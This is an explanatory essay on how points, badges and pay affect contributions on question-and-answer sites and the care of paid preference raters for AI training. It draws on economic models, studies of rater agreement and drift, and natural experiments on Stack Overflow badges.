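Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2018), in *The Size Conundrum*, studied whether a site's supply of answers keeps up with its questions. They used the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to relate output to inputs such as labour and capital:

N_a = A × N_q^a × U_a^b

N_a is the number of answers in a month, N_q the number of questions and U_a the number of people who answer. The constant A reflects how productive the site is overall. The exponents a and b measure how strongly the number of answers responds to questions and to answerers, respectively. On Academia, a Stack Exchange site about university life, a was 0.18 and b was 0.65, so 1% more questions went with about 0.18% more answers, and 1% more answerers with about 0.65% more.

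Exponents below 1 mean that each addition brings less than the one before. As a site grows, most of the additional members write only a few answers. People also have less reason to answer a question that already has a good answer.

Suppose a site has A = 31.7, a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. In a month with 1,000 questions and 100 answerers, it receives 31.7 × 1,000^0.2 × 100^0.6, or about 2,000 answers. If questions and answerers both double, the number of answers grows by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

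| Questions | Answerers | Answers | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 3,482 | 1.74 |
| 8,000 | 800 | 10,556 | 1.32 |
| 32,000 | 3,200 | 32,000 | 1.00 |

When both inputs grow k-fold, the number of answers per question changes by a factor of k^(a + b − 1). This ratio falls if a + b is less than 1, as it is on Academia. Once the ratio drops below one, some questions must go unanswered. A site can avoid this if its answerers increase faster than its questions. If the invented site doubled its answerers but still had 1,000 questions, it would receive about 50% more answers.

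Dev and colleagues fitted the model to 156 Stack Exchange sites. Using one year of data, it predicted the next year's monthly answers with an average error of about 12% of each site's range. On most sites, particularly those with more than 500 active participants a month, answers per question fell as the number of users rose. On Super User, a site for computer enthusiasts, a 1% increase in users was associated with 0.95% fewer answers per question. The shares of questions with any answer and with an accepted answer also fell. Only five sites showed a strong trend in the other direction, including the theoretical computer science site, where a 1% increase in users was associated with 0.8% more answers per question.

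Dev and colleagues' main explanation is that the average user asks more questions than they answer. Bachschi, Hannák and colleagues (*From Asking to Answering*, 2020) found the same imbalance on Stack Overflow. By 2019, nearly one in three members with at least five posts had never written an answer, and members active in larger subject communities were less likely to write one.

Sites usually get bigger as they get older, so some of the apparent effect of size in the model may come from age. The model also counts answers without grading them and treats all answerers as interchangeable, so it can't predict what happens when experts leave. The main problem it describes has no close match in paid rating, where a client can assign every comparison to someone. A shortage of raters there would mean higher costs or fewer labels per comparison.

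### How often paid raters agree

Preference labels usually have no known right answer, so researchers often measure agreement between raters. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, reported that its labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Agreement can be much lower on harder material. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to rank AI-written research reports in sets of three. The experts spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set and agreed 55% of the time. The paper lists comparable evaluations with agreement between 68% and 84%, but they used different questions, raters and AI systems.

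Low agreement may mean that people want different things, or that each person is inconsistent. Asking the same person twice helps distinguish the two. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten paid participants compared pairs of answers to their own chatbot queries, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

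Suppose a rater has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability p. Two independent judgements of the same pair by that rater match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals the observed 0.68 when p is 0.8. Two raters with the same usual choices and the same p would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. The sample is small, and a repeat marked "about the same" counts as a mismatch, so the true consistency may be higher. Even so, much of the disagreement in preference data could come from raters' inconsistency rather than differences in taste.

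Other tasks give steadier results. The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar two answers were, and their scores were highly stable when they later rated the same pairs in reverse order. Judging similarity may be easier than choosing a favourite.

Inconsistency can also push results in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public datasets of human ratings. In one, a person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on separate occasions. In the other, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The study didn't test whether raters became less consistent as they went on, so these figures don't measure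 decline.

Collecting several labels for each pair reduces noise in the ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) used pairs of chatbot answers from real user traffic, with three people judging each pair. Test sets with a single judgement per pair were too noisy to reliably distinguish trained reward models from untrained baselines, while pairs with unanimous judgements gave a stable test. Unanimous pairs are probably also the easiest, so a reward model that does well on them may still do poorly on pairs that are harder to judge.

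### Changes between batches

The clearest recent record of falling agreement comes from a small project outside chatbot training. In Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues' *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

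kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, chance agreement is 20%, so the share of matching labels dropped from about 94% to 68%. Reporting only the overall kappa of 0.76, which still counts as "excellent" on a common scale, would hide this decline.

Abdulmumin and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall in agreement. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that change came before agreement fell. Tweet length made almost no difference. Two students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of inattention. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they all labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65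 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out and overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines.

Conversation among the students may partly explain the near-perfect early agreement, which the researchers treat as the standard from which the students slipped. Three people who reach the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together, and even a little conversation would raise agreement. The platform hid their labels from each other but couldn't stop them talking. If they did talk, part of the fall in agreement came from the students starting to work independently, and the later labels could better reflect their own judgments.

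Agreement between annotators can also change because the team changes. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. Their agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches under the same guidelines, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of the variation depended on which annotators were in the team. A manager who saw only the batch averages might have blamed fatigue or difficult material.

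An individual rater's standard can also shift between days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages from research papers as annoying or not, with some passages secretly repeated. One annotator marked 5.6% of passages from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. Tiredness should have changed the rate gradually within each batch, so a change of standard between the two days is more likely.

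### Telling drift from a change in the work

An outdated answer on a public question-answering site stays on the page, where any reader can comment on it and any researcher can download its history. Preference labels usually don't get this kind of later review, because few people see the pair of responses again once the label is in a training set. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely include repeated items, so outsiders can't check whether raters have changed.

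*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that available preference datasets usually omit time on task, breaks and workload, and sometimes don't identify the rater. The companies that run the rating platforms could record all of this, and would then know more about their raters' working conditions than Stack Exchange's public data shows about its members.

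Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stress or fatigue could bias a reward model if it affects many raters in the same way. They present this as a hypothesis and have no new rater data. As an illustration, suppose fresh raters choose a careful answer over a flashy one 70% of the time, while tired raters choose it only 50% of the time. If tired raters supply a quarter of the labels, the overall rate is 65%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.62. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but the gap would still be too small.

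A better language model can produce a similar pattern even if the raters don't change. Suppose an early model writes pairs of answers whose scores differ by 2 points. Each rater picks the better answer 88% of the time, and two raters agree on 79% of pairs. A later model's answers differ by only 0.5 points, so the same raters pick the better answer 62% of the time and agree on 53% of pairs. Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models reported that as the models improved, raters marked a growing share of pairs as nearly equal.

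New guidelines can have a similar effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement (kappa) from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. A company that updates its guidelines and its model in the same month could therefore see agreement fall even if its raters work as carefully as before.

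Companies can separate some of these causes by mixing old pairs into new batches, with the original instructions and without telling the raters. If raters judge the old pairs as consistently as before but disagree more about the new ones, the new pairs are probably harder. If their choices on the old pairs change, the raters have changed. They haven't necessarily become worse at judging, because someone who has spent a year reading better answers may have good reason to think less of an old one.

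## Economic models of what people do for points and pay

A rater's judgements may get worse because the rater is tired or has noticed that careful work pays no better than quick work. Economic models describe how people would act if they weighed every reward against the effort it takes. Nobody does this all the time, but the models help to distinguish rewards that encourage care from rewards that only encourage people to do more of whatever is counted.

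### The badge model

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled a site member who keeps choosing what to do next. The member has a habitual mix of activities, p, which includes everything done away from the site, but can choose a different mix, x, at any step. If a records how many actions of each type the member has taken so far, that position is worth

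U(a) = Σ I_b(a) × V_b + θ × Σ x_i × U(a + e_i) − g(x, p)

The first term adds up the value V_b of each badge the member holds (I_b is 1 for a badge the member has and 0 otherwise). The second is the expected worth of the next position, where x_i is the chance that the next action is of type i and a + e_i is the position it leads to. Because the member may leave the site for good at any time, the model multiplies this expected worth by θ, the chance of staying for another step, so a distant badge counts for less than a near one. The third term is the penalty for departing from habit, which Anderson and colleagues set as the squared distance between x and p.

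Suppose a member is ten votes short of a badge. By habit, 20% of the member's actions are votes, and after each action there is a 5% chance of leaving, so θ is 0.95. The badge is worth 0.5 at every step once the member has it. Members stay for 20 more steps on average, which makes the badge worth 10 in total. If the only choices are voting and doing something else, the cost of departing from habit is 2(x − 0.2)², and being k votes short is worth the highest value that any x can give to

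U(k) = [0.95 × x × U(k − 1) − 2(x − 0.2)²] / [1 − 0.95 × (1 − x)]

The denominator accounts for steps on which the member does something else and stays k votes short. Since U(0) is 10, we can use the formula to calculate U(1), then U(2), and so on up to U(10).

| Votes short of the badge | Share of actions that are votes | Worth of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 40% | 4.7 |
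| 1 | 51% | 8.7 |
| 0 (badge earned) | 20% | 10 |

Members vote faster as they get closer to the badge, then return to their usual rate as soon as they earn it. With the extra votes, a member's chance of earning the badge before leaving the site rises from about 10% to about 27%.

The formula ignores whether votes are right, so a vote cast at a glance moves a member as far towards a badge as one cast after reading every answer. Anderson and colleagues noticed that members' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the Electorate badge, which requires 600 question votes, than afterwards. Hurried approval would explain this, but they did not establish the cause. They also compared the model only with average behaviour and never fitted it to individuals, as Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*. The model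 therefore can't show how many members badges steer.

In the model, a low target stops motivating people once they reach it, and a very high one seems too remote to pursue. In one of Anderson and colleagues' simulations, a member would have taken only about five of the rewarded actions without a badge, yet the best target was 75. Two badges of equal value, spaced well apart, also produced more activity than a single badge worth their combined value. Liu and Miao describe another way to avoid an impossible target, which is to give the badge to a set share of top contributors instead of everyone who meets a fixed standard. Some people will then always find it worth competing for.

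### Contests for votes and best answers

Points for answers depend partly on other people's judgement, so they can reward quality as well as quantity. How much they reward quality depends on the point values. Suppose a member has ten minutes and can write either five quick answers, each with a 10% chance of being the asker's choice, or one careful answer with a 60% chance. Under Yahoo's rules, the quick answers earn an average of 30 points in total, 25 of them for posting, and the careful answer earns an average of 11. Under Stack Overflow's acceptance bonus, the averages are 7.5 points for the quick answers and 9 for the careful one.

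Stack Overflow's rule rewards careful answers in this example only because the questions are hard to answer quickly. If the member finds five easy questions and each quick answer has a 30% chance of acceptance, those answers earn 22.5 points on average. The bonus is the same for easy and hard questions, so it draws people towards easy ones even when every accepted answer is good.

In *Implementing Optimal Outcomes in Social Computing*, Ghosh and Hummel (2012) studied contests in which the best answer wins a larger reward than the others. When quality depends only on what people already know, a site can always find point values that attract those who know enough and deter everyone else. The reward for taking part has to stay low, because otherwise people will post answers they expect to lose.

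The result changes when quality also depends on effort. Suppose the prize is 10 points and a weaker answerer faces an expert who will write the better answer regardless. If the asker always recognises the better answer, the weaker answerer gains nothing by trying harder. If the asker sometimes gets it wrong, and extra work raises the weaker answerer's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, that work is worth two points. Ghosh and Hummel proved that perfect judging can never draw full effort from everyone who takes part, while imperfect judging can, provided that the burden of extra effort doesn't rise too quickly. Picking winners at random would remove the incentive again. Ghosh and Hummel suggest that a site might deliberately add some noise to its rankings. This could help a site that wants several good answers to each question, but it would make the rankings less useful as training data.

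A contest can also affect when people answer. *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2014) models a contest in which each person knows one useful fact and a later answer can include everything in the earlier ones. The asker closes the question once an answer is good enough, and the latest answer wins. The asker's standard is equally likely to be any value up to that of all the facts combined.

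Suppose two people can answer a question. If the asker wants somewhere to have lunch, the first suggestion might provide 80% of the value of both, since the asker needs only one. A person who answers first then wins the points 80% of the time against a rival who waits, so both answer immediately. If the asker wants a plan for a day in Boston, the suggestions are worth more in combination, and the first might provide only 20% of the value. The person who waits then wins 80% of the time, so both wait until the last moment. Sharing the points according to how much each answer adds fixes the delay for many such questions, but Jain and colleagues proved that no rule satisfying three reasonable conditions can guarantee prompt answers to every question.

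In this model, answering takes no effort, so people never have to trade care for speed. In practice, faster answers are often less careful, and Stack Overflow's rules favour speed because an early answer can collect votes before others are posted. May, Wachs and Hannak (2018) report earlier findings that answering quickly, and ideally first, is among the best ways to gain reputation there. Askers also want speed, and *Harvesting Collective Intelligence* (2010) modelled those on Yahoo Answers as gaining from each additional answer but losing from the wait. If they settle for the first adequate answer, someone who takes an hour to write a better one may post it too late.

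### When care is worth a rater's time

Paid raters seldom compete in this way, but their client faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The client can see which answer a rater chose but not how carefully the rater read the two. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a rater's hidden effort as a number η between 0 and 1, the share of comparisons the rater reads carefully. The rater chooses at random on the rest.

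Care pays if the expected loss from carelessness exceeds the cost of the extra time:

chance of a check × improvement in the chance of passing × pay at stake > cost of care

Suppose reading two answers carefully takes four minutes, guessing takes one, and the rater values time at $15 an hour. Careful reading then costs the rater 75 cents more per comparison than guessing. On a check question with a clear answer, a careful rater is right 95% of the time and a guesser 50%, so care raises the chance of passing by 45 percentage points. When the two answers are closer in quality, suppose the rater and the expert who checks the work would each independently pick the better one 80% of the time. A careful rater then matches the expert 68% of the time, only 18 points more often than a guesser.

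| Chance that a comparison is checked | Pay at stake needed, clear answer | Pay at stake needed, close call |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $83 | $208 |
| 5% | $33 | $83 |
| 10% | $17 | $42 |
| 20% | $8 | $21 |

Suppose the client pays $1 per comparison and the only penalty for a mistake is losing that dollar. Even if the client checks everything, being careful saves the rater at most 45 cents, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile. The client has to threaten the pay for a whole batch or the rater's future work. Platforms can make such threats. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a worker on Outlier, a platform for AI training work, who described people losing both their place and their pay after trying to cheat.

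But removing raters after a single failed check would be a poor rule. If the client checks 2% of comparisons and a fully careful rater gets 5% of those checks wrong, that rater will fail a check about once every 1,000 comparisons. After 1,000 comparisons each, the client would have removed about 63% of its careful raters. A sensible client therefore looks at a rater's score over many checks.

### Bonuses and the pass mark

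A simple way to use that score is to offer base pay plus a bonus for reaching a pass mark, but raters then have no reason to do better than the mark requires. More checks make the score more accurate, but they also make it safer for a rater to aim just above the mark, because bad luck is less likely to pull the score below it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a pass mark with a bonus that rises steadily with the score. They calculated how far the client falls short of what it could achieve if it could see effort directly. With n checks, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass mark and 1/n under the steady bonus. Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts it to about 42% of its former size with a pass mark and to 25% with the steady bonus. No contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than the steady bonus. These formulas describe the trend as checks accumulate, so a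 pass mark may be better when there are only a few. The result also assumes that raters can adjust their effort by small amounts. Earlier work found that a pass mark is best when raters can choose only between a few fixed levels, such as careful and careless.

### How to check a rater

Any of these bonuses needs a reliable score. A client can't judge a rater by how well the finished model performs, because training mixes that rater's labels with other people's and often with AI-written ones. The client can ask an expert to repeat some of the comparisons, but many are so close that careful people disagree. Using three public preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 expert checks to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. They note that a client who could afford those checks could hire the experts to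 do the rating instead.

Their alternative is to show a rater some pairs twice. If careful judgements are random on a share δ of repeats, a rater who is careful on a share η of pairs makes the same choice both times with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time. This method needs no expert and works even when raters have different tastes.

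The method needs careful people to be consistent, and they may not be. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64, and someone who was careful on 80% of pairs would have repeated 64% of their choices. A client would need many repeats to detect such a small difference. The formula also assumes that careless raters choose at random, so a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass every repeat.

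Check questions can catch that rater if the better answer is sometimes the shorter one. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for these questions. The right answer should be close to certain, so that a mistake reflects carelessness instead of taste. The question should also look like ordinary work, because raters who recognise a check can be careful only on the checks. Their method selects the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and human experts can then filter the selection. In most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident. They recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred questions, since raters could learn to recognise a small set.

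An experiment tested this with 90 raters on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Some check questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by the method, and others contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. Raters who got all the ordinary-looking checks right were more accurate on the rest of their work than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the one for the instruction checks, so the ordinary-looking checks were better at identifying careful raters. The experiment doesn't show that check questions make raters more careful, because it grouped them by how they did on the checks.

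Another limitation of questions with near-certain answers is that a rater who skims may get them right and still do badly on close calls. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, the check questions it selects may reward raters for favouring them too, unless the experts notice.

### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so it doesn't require known answers. The simplest version pays two raters when they choose the same answer. Liu and Miao describe an analysis of a similar scheme, the ESP game, in which two strangers saw the same picture and earned points for typing the same label. If players want to match as quickly as possible, both do best by making little effort and typing the most common words first. The labels were often too general to describe the picture well. When rare matches are worth more, high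 effort becomes the best strategy.

Raters have similar shortcuts. Suppose each careful rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, length is unrelated to quality, and the client shuffles the order of the answers. The client might pay $1 whenever two raters make the same choice on a pair. To discourage fixed habits, it could also subtract $1 whenever one rater's choice on that pair matches the other's choice on an unrelated pair.

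| What both raters do | Match on the same pair | Match on unrelated pairs | Simple payment | Payment after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| Always pick the first answer | 100% | 100% | $1.00 | $0 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The subtraction removes the reward for always picking the first answer, but raters still earn more by picking the longer answer than by reading both. Two raters who go by length choose the same answer in each pair, whereas careful readers sometimes disagree.

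This shortcut increases a rater's matches only if the other rater uses it too. With a careful partner, picking by length matches 50% of the time and reading matches 68%. But those 18 percentage points are worth only 18 cents, and reading carefully costs 75 cents in the earlier example. Raters could settle on length without discussing it, since it is an obvious feature. A company that drops raters for often disagreeing with the majority creates much the same incentive, even if it never pays for agreement.

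### Public reputation and private records

The badge model counts a badge's value at every step after the member earns it, which makes sense on a site where the badge stays beside a public name. *Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) treats badges as symbols of status within a community. Reputation may also help members find work. *A Study of Stack Overflow Careers* (Xu and colleagues, 2015) found that members cut their reputation-earning activity by 25% after they got a new job.

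A rater's record is usually private and can end with the contract, so a badge on a rating platform is probably worth much less. In the worked example, reducing the badge's total value from 10 to 1 lowers the share of votes one step before the badge from 51% to 25%, barely above the habitual share.

For a rater, the nearest equivalent to a lasting reputation is access to future work, which is worth less as the contract runs out. Suppose the client checks 2% of comparisons and ends the contract if a rater fails a check. According to the table above, a rater must stand to lose at least $83 to have reason to take care on clear comparisons. A rater with $200 left to earn has that reason, but no longer has it on the last day, when only $40 is left.

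The contest models apply only to raters who can choose their own tasks, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Jain and colleagues cite a finding that users of Taskcn, a Chinese site where people compete for paid tasks, learned to pick tasks with few rivals. When a client assigns the comparisons, raters can't look for easy ones, but payment per item still rewards them for hurrying. Ghosh and Hummel assume that points cost a site nothing, so the site can raise the prize until people respond. A client has to pay for every increase, which limits what it can offer.

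All these models assume that a reward adds to people's other motivations, which may be wrong for volunteers. Qiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Mitigating the Adverse Effect of Monetary Incentives on Voluntary Contributions Online* that small payments can weaken volunteers' own motivation and lower the quality of their work. Raters who came for the money probably have less of that motivation to lose, but they also have less reason to take care when no reward depends on it.

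## Natural experiments and field trials of badges, reputation and pay

The badge model predicts that members speed up as they get close to earning a badge and slow down once they have it. Stack Overflow records the time of every vote, so researchers could compare this prediction with what members did. Other researchers studied what happened when the site added a badge or a member changed jobs, and some paid for answers to see what they got for the money.

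### The rise in voting before a badge

Anderson and colleagues used Stack Overflow's activity records from July 2008 to the end of 2010 to study two voting badges, Civic Duty (300 votes of any kind) and Electorate (600 votes on questions). They set day 0 as the day each member earned the badge, then averaged the number of actions on each day before and after it. They kept only members who were active for at least 60 days both before and after day 0, so that each day's average covered the same people.

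Voting rose substantially before day 0, then almost immediately fell back to near its earlier level. Members kept asking and answering questions at much the same rate, so most of the extra votes came from extra time on the site. However, votes on answers, which don't count towards the 600 needed for Electorate, fell in the days before members earned that badge. Members were apparently moving some of their voting from answers to questions, which left fewer votes for ranking answers.

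### How lining up the dates creates a false peak

Hoernle and colleagues showed that a peak on day 0 would appear even if nobody cared about the badge. Suppose a member casts one vote on nine days out of ten and 11 votes on the tenth, which is 20 votes in ten days, or two a day on average. Since 11 of every 20 votes fall on a busy day, the 600th vote, which earns the badge, has a 55% chance of falling on one. The expected number of votes that day is 0.55 × 11 + 0.45 × 1, or 6.5. A graph of many such members would show voting at more than three times its usual level on day 0, even though none had changed their habits.

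For a member whose daily votes vary at random around a steady average, and a target that is large compared with that average, the general result is

expected votes on the day of the badge = mean + variance / mean

In the example, the mean is 2 and the variance is 9, which again gives 6.5. A member who casts exactly two votes every day has no variance and so no false peak. If a company gave paid raters a bonus for their 1,000th comparison, its records would show the same false peak in work on the day they earned it, even among raters who had never heard of the bonus.

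Lining up members' records by badge date can exaggerate the rise in voting around day 0, but it can't explain why members voted more before the badge than after it. If members' habits are steady, the false peak is symmetric, so they cast as many votes on average three days before the badge as three days after it. Runs of busy days widen the peak equally on both sides.

### How many members respond

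Hoernle and colleagues estimated how many members badges influence by fitting a model to daily votes from January 2017 to April 2019 by 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge. The model gives each member a usual level of activity and estimates how closely they follow a shared pattern of speeding up before the badge and slowing down after it. About 42% of members barely followed the pattern. About 21% followed it strongly, and their voting fell to almost nothing after the badge. The other 37% were in between, and the researchers acknowledged that a single pattern described them poorly.

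The first model allowed members to follow the pattern to any degree. In a 2022 journal version, Hoernle and colleagues instead assumed that a member either follows it or doesn't. They made this distinction separately for the number of days on which a member votes and the number of votes cast on an active day, and so sorted 5,701 holders of the Electorate badge into four groups.

| Response to the badge | Share of members |
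|---|---|
| No change | 63.2% |
| More votes per active day before it, then back to the usual level | 19.8% |
| More votes and more active days before it, then almost no voting | 13.5% |
| Steady voting before it, then fewer active days | 3.5% |

The share of unsteered members rose from 42% to 63% between the two versions, probably in large part because the later model has no middle category. The later result also differs on what members did after earning the badge. Of those who cast more votes per day before the badge, about 59% went on voting at their usual level afterwards.

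Badges can matter even if they steer only a minority of users, because a few people cast many of the votes. Holders of Stack Overflow's Electorate badge were 0.18% of voters but had cast 38.4% of the votes.

Both versions look for a change around the date of the award, so they would miss a badge's effect if it had got someone into the habit of voting months earlier and the habit lasted. The researchers also surveyed 70 contributors, of whom 87% said that increasing their own knowledge was a reason for taking part, 50% named reputation and 24% named badges. Among those who voted, 13% said they did so partly for a badge. The respondents had clicked an advertisement on the site and received $10, so they may not be typical, but their answers are consistent with the finding that badges influence only a minority.

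### A test with false targets

Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues (2020), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, checked for real steering in the same kind of graph by lining up members' histories on the 500th, 590th and 610th votes as well as on the 600th, which earns the badge. If lining up the dates alone produced the peak, it should look the same at any number.

The graph for the 610th vote had a much lower peak than the one for the 600th, and voting began to fall well before the 610th vote, as it would if members slowed down after earning the badge at 600. The graph for the 590th vote looked much like the one for the 600th, possibly because many members passed both numbers on the same day. The test is good evidence of some steering, but it doesn't show how much of the peak steering caused.

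Yanovsky and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of member respond differently from others. They studied people who had earned a badge for 80 edits to other people's posts, and some had later earned another for 500. They sorted these members by how many days a week they usually edited and how many edits they made on those days. The most active group made more than about eight edits a week and the least active generally made less than one.

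The most active members sped up sharply just before the 80-edit badge and, contrary to the badge model, kept up the higher rate for weeks afterwards. The least active returned to their old habits. The researchers suggest that a first substantial badge can lead some people to pursue more.

The problem with this interpretation is that all three groups edited at about the same rate until a few days before the badge. The researchers seem to have sorted members by their activity over the whole period, including after the badge, so anyone who edited heavily afterwards would be likely to land in the most active group for that reason alone. The same problem affects their finding that people who went on to earn the 500-edit badge increased their editing after the first badge, since those who had slowed down were less likely to earn it.

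When Yanovsky and colleagues applied Hoernle's method, the order reversed. The method classed about 38% of medium-activity members as steered but only 12% of the most active. The formula for the false peak may explain part of the difference, because members who edit in large bursts have high variance and so a large false peak. A client that tested a bonus on its most productive raters might likewise see little real effect and wrongly conclude that bonuses don't work on anyone.

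### Reputation thresholds and the end of a reward

Privileges appear to steer even fewer people than badges do. Of 71,795 members who reached 1,000 reputation points, Hoernle and colleagues classed about 96% as unsteered. Members can't speed up their progress towards a reputation target as easily as towards a voting badge, because most reputation points depend on other people's votes. Yet most surveyed contributors said that privileges motivated them to seek a higher score. Both findings can be true if that motivation is constant, since the method detects only changes near the target.

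Members' behavior at 2,000 reputation points is clearer evidence that points matter. Below that total, members earn points when others accept their edits. Above it, their edits take effect without review but no longer earn points. Editing became easier, but the average rate of editing fell to almost zero. Some members had evidently been editing for the points. The drop doesn't show whether their edits were bad, and the site may have wanted all of them.

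### Three badges for doing something once

A better test of a badge compares behaviour with and without it. In July 2010, Stack Overflow introduced three badges, each awarded the first time a member did something that members could already do. *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges* (Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2017) uses this change as a natural experiment.

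Members earned the Tag Editor badge by editing the description of a subject tag. The other two badges were for offering bounties, reputation points that a member gives up to attract a better answer. Members earned Promoter by offering a bounty on their own question and Investor by offering one on someone else's.

The researchers estimated how quickly eligible members first took each action before and after the badge was introduced. Because behaviour on the site was always changing, they repeated the calculation for many dates when no badge was introduced. They counted a badge as effective only if the change at its introduction was larger than the changes at nearly all of these dates.

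| Badge | False dates with a larger change | Rate of first-time use after the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Tag Editor | 0.4% | more than four times as high |
| Investor | 1.7% | more than four times as high |
| Promoter | 30.9% | no clear effect |

Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the badges worked where members otherwise had little to gain. People who offer a bounty on their own question already want the answer, so a badge adds little incentive. By contrast, only 93 of 6,396 eligible members had described a tag before there was a badge for doing so.

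Three badges are too few to establish this explanation, but data on the tags also support it. Describing a rarely used tag helps few people. Yet the rate at which members wrote descriptions rose about tenfold for the less popular half of tags after the badge was introduced, and did not change for the most popular 1%.

Another possible cause is that members were discovering new features. Stack Overflow had allowed members to write tag descriptions only shortly before it introduced the badge, so use would probably have grown anyway. This explanation is less convincing for Investor, because people with questions of their own should also have heard about bounties, but there was no clear change in first-time use for Promoter.

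The effect on tag descriptions was also short-lived. The real site at first added descriptions faster than a simulation of the site without the badge, but soon it was adding them no faster. The researchers think members had by then described the tags that the badge made worth describing. The badge also rewarded only a first attempt, so it gave members no reason to make another.

In late 2010 several members found ways to profit from offering bounties, and other members then tried bounties for the first time. The site responded by raising the minimum bounty. Part of the growth in use that autumn therefore came from people exploiting the rules, and anyone judging bounties only by how many were offered would have counted that growth as success.

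### What contributors do after finding a job

Some members want reputation because employers can see it. Stack Overflow once ran an employment site where invited members posted CVs linked to their answers. In *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, an early draft of their study, Xu, Nian and Cabral (2014) used these CVs to find American members who had changed jobs with a gap of no more than a month. They compared each person's activity in the months before and after the change.

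People with a new job may have less time, so the researchers compared answering, which earns reputation, with editing, which they assumed earns none. Having less time should reduce both, while losing a career motive should mainly reduce answering.

The published version of *What Makes Geeks Tick?* reports that activity that earns reputation fell by 23.7% after the move, while other activity fell by 7.4%. Dividing the remaining 76.3% by the remaining 92.6% gives 82.4%, so activity that earns reputation fell by nearly 18% after adjusting for the general loss of activity.

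The comparison is imperfect because edits earn points for members below 2,000 reputation. If the sample included many such members, their editing may also have declined for career reasons, and the estimate would be too low. But everyone in the sample had joined a site for showing their answers to employers, so career motives were probably stronger among them than among ordinary members.

Members who had just found a job wrote fewer answers, but in the 2014 draft their average number of votes per answer did not change noticeably. Career motives apparently led members to write more answers without visibly changing how good readers found them.

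### What money bought at Google Answers

Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let people set a price of $2 to $200 for an answer. Only "Researchers" chosen by Google could collect the money. They received 75% of the price and sometimes a tip. An unhappy asker could demand a refund, and each Researcher's average rating was public.

Chen, Ho and Kim (2008), in *Knowledge Market Design*, posted real questions that people had sent to the Internet Public Library, a free service run by volunteers. They chose 100 questions that their assistants could answer in ten to thirty minutes and for which further work would improve the answer. They varied the price and the promise of a tip. Before any tip, a Researcher earned $15 from a fixed price of $20 and $22.50 from a fixed price of $30.

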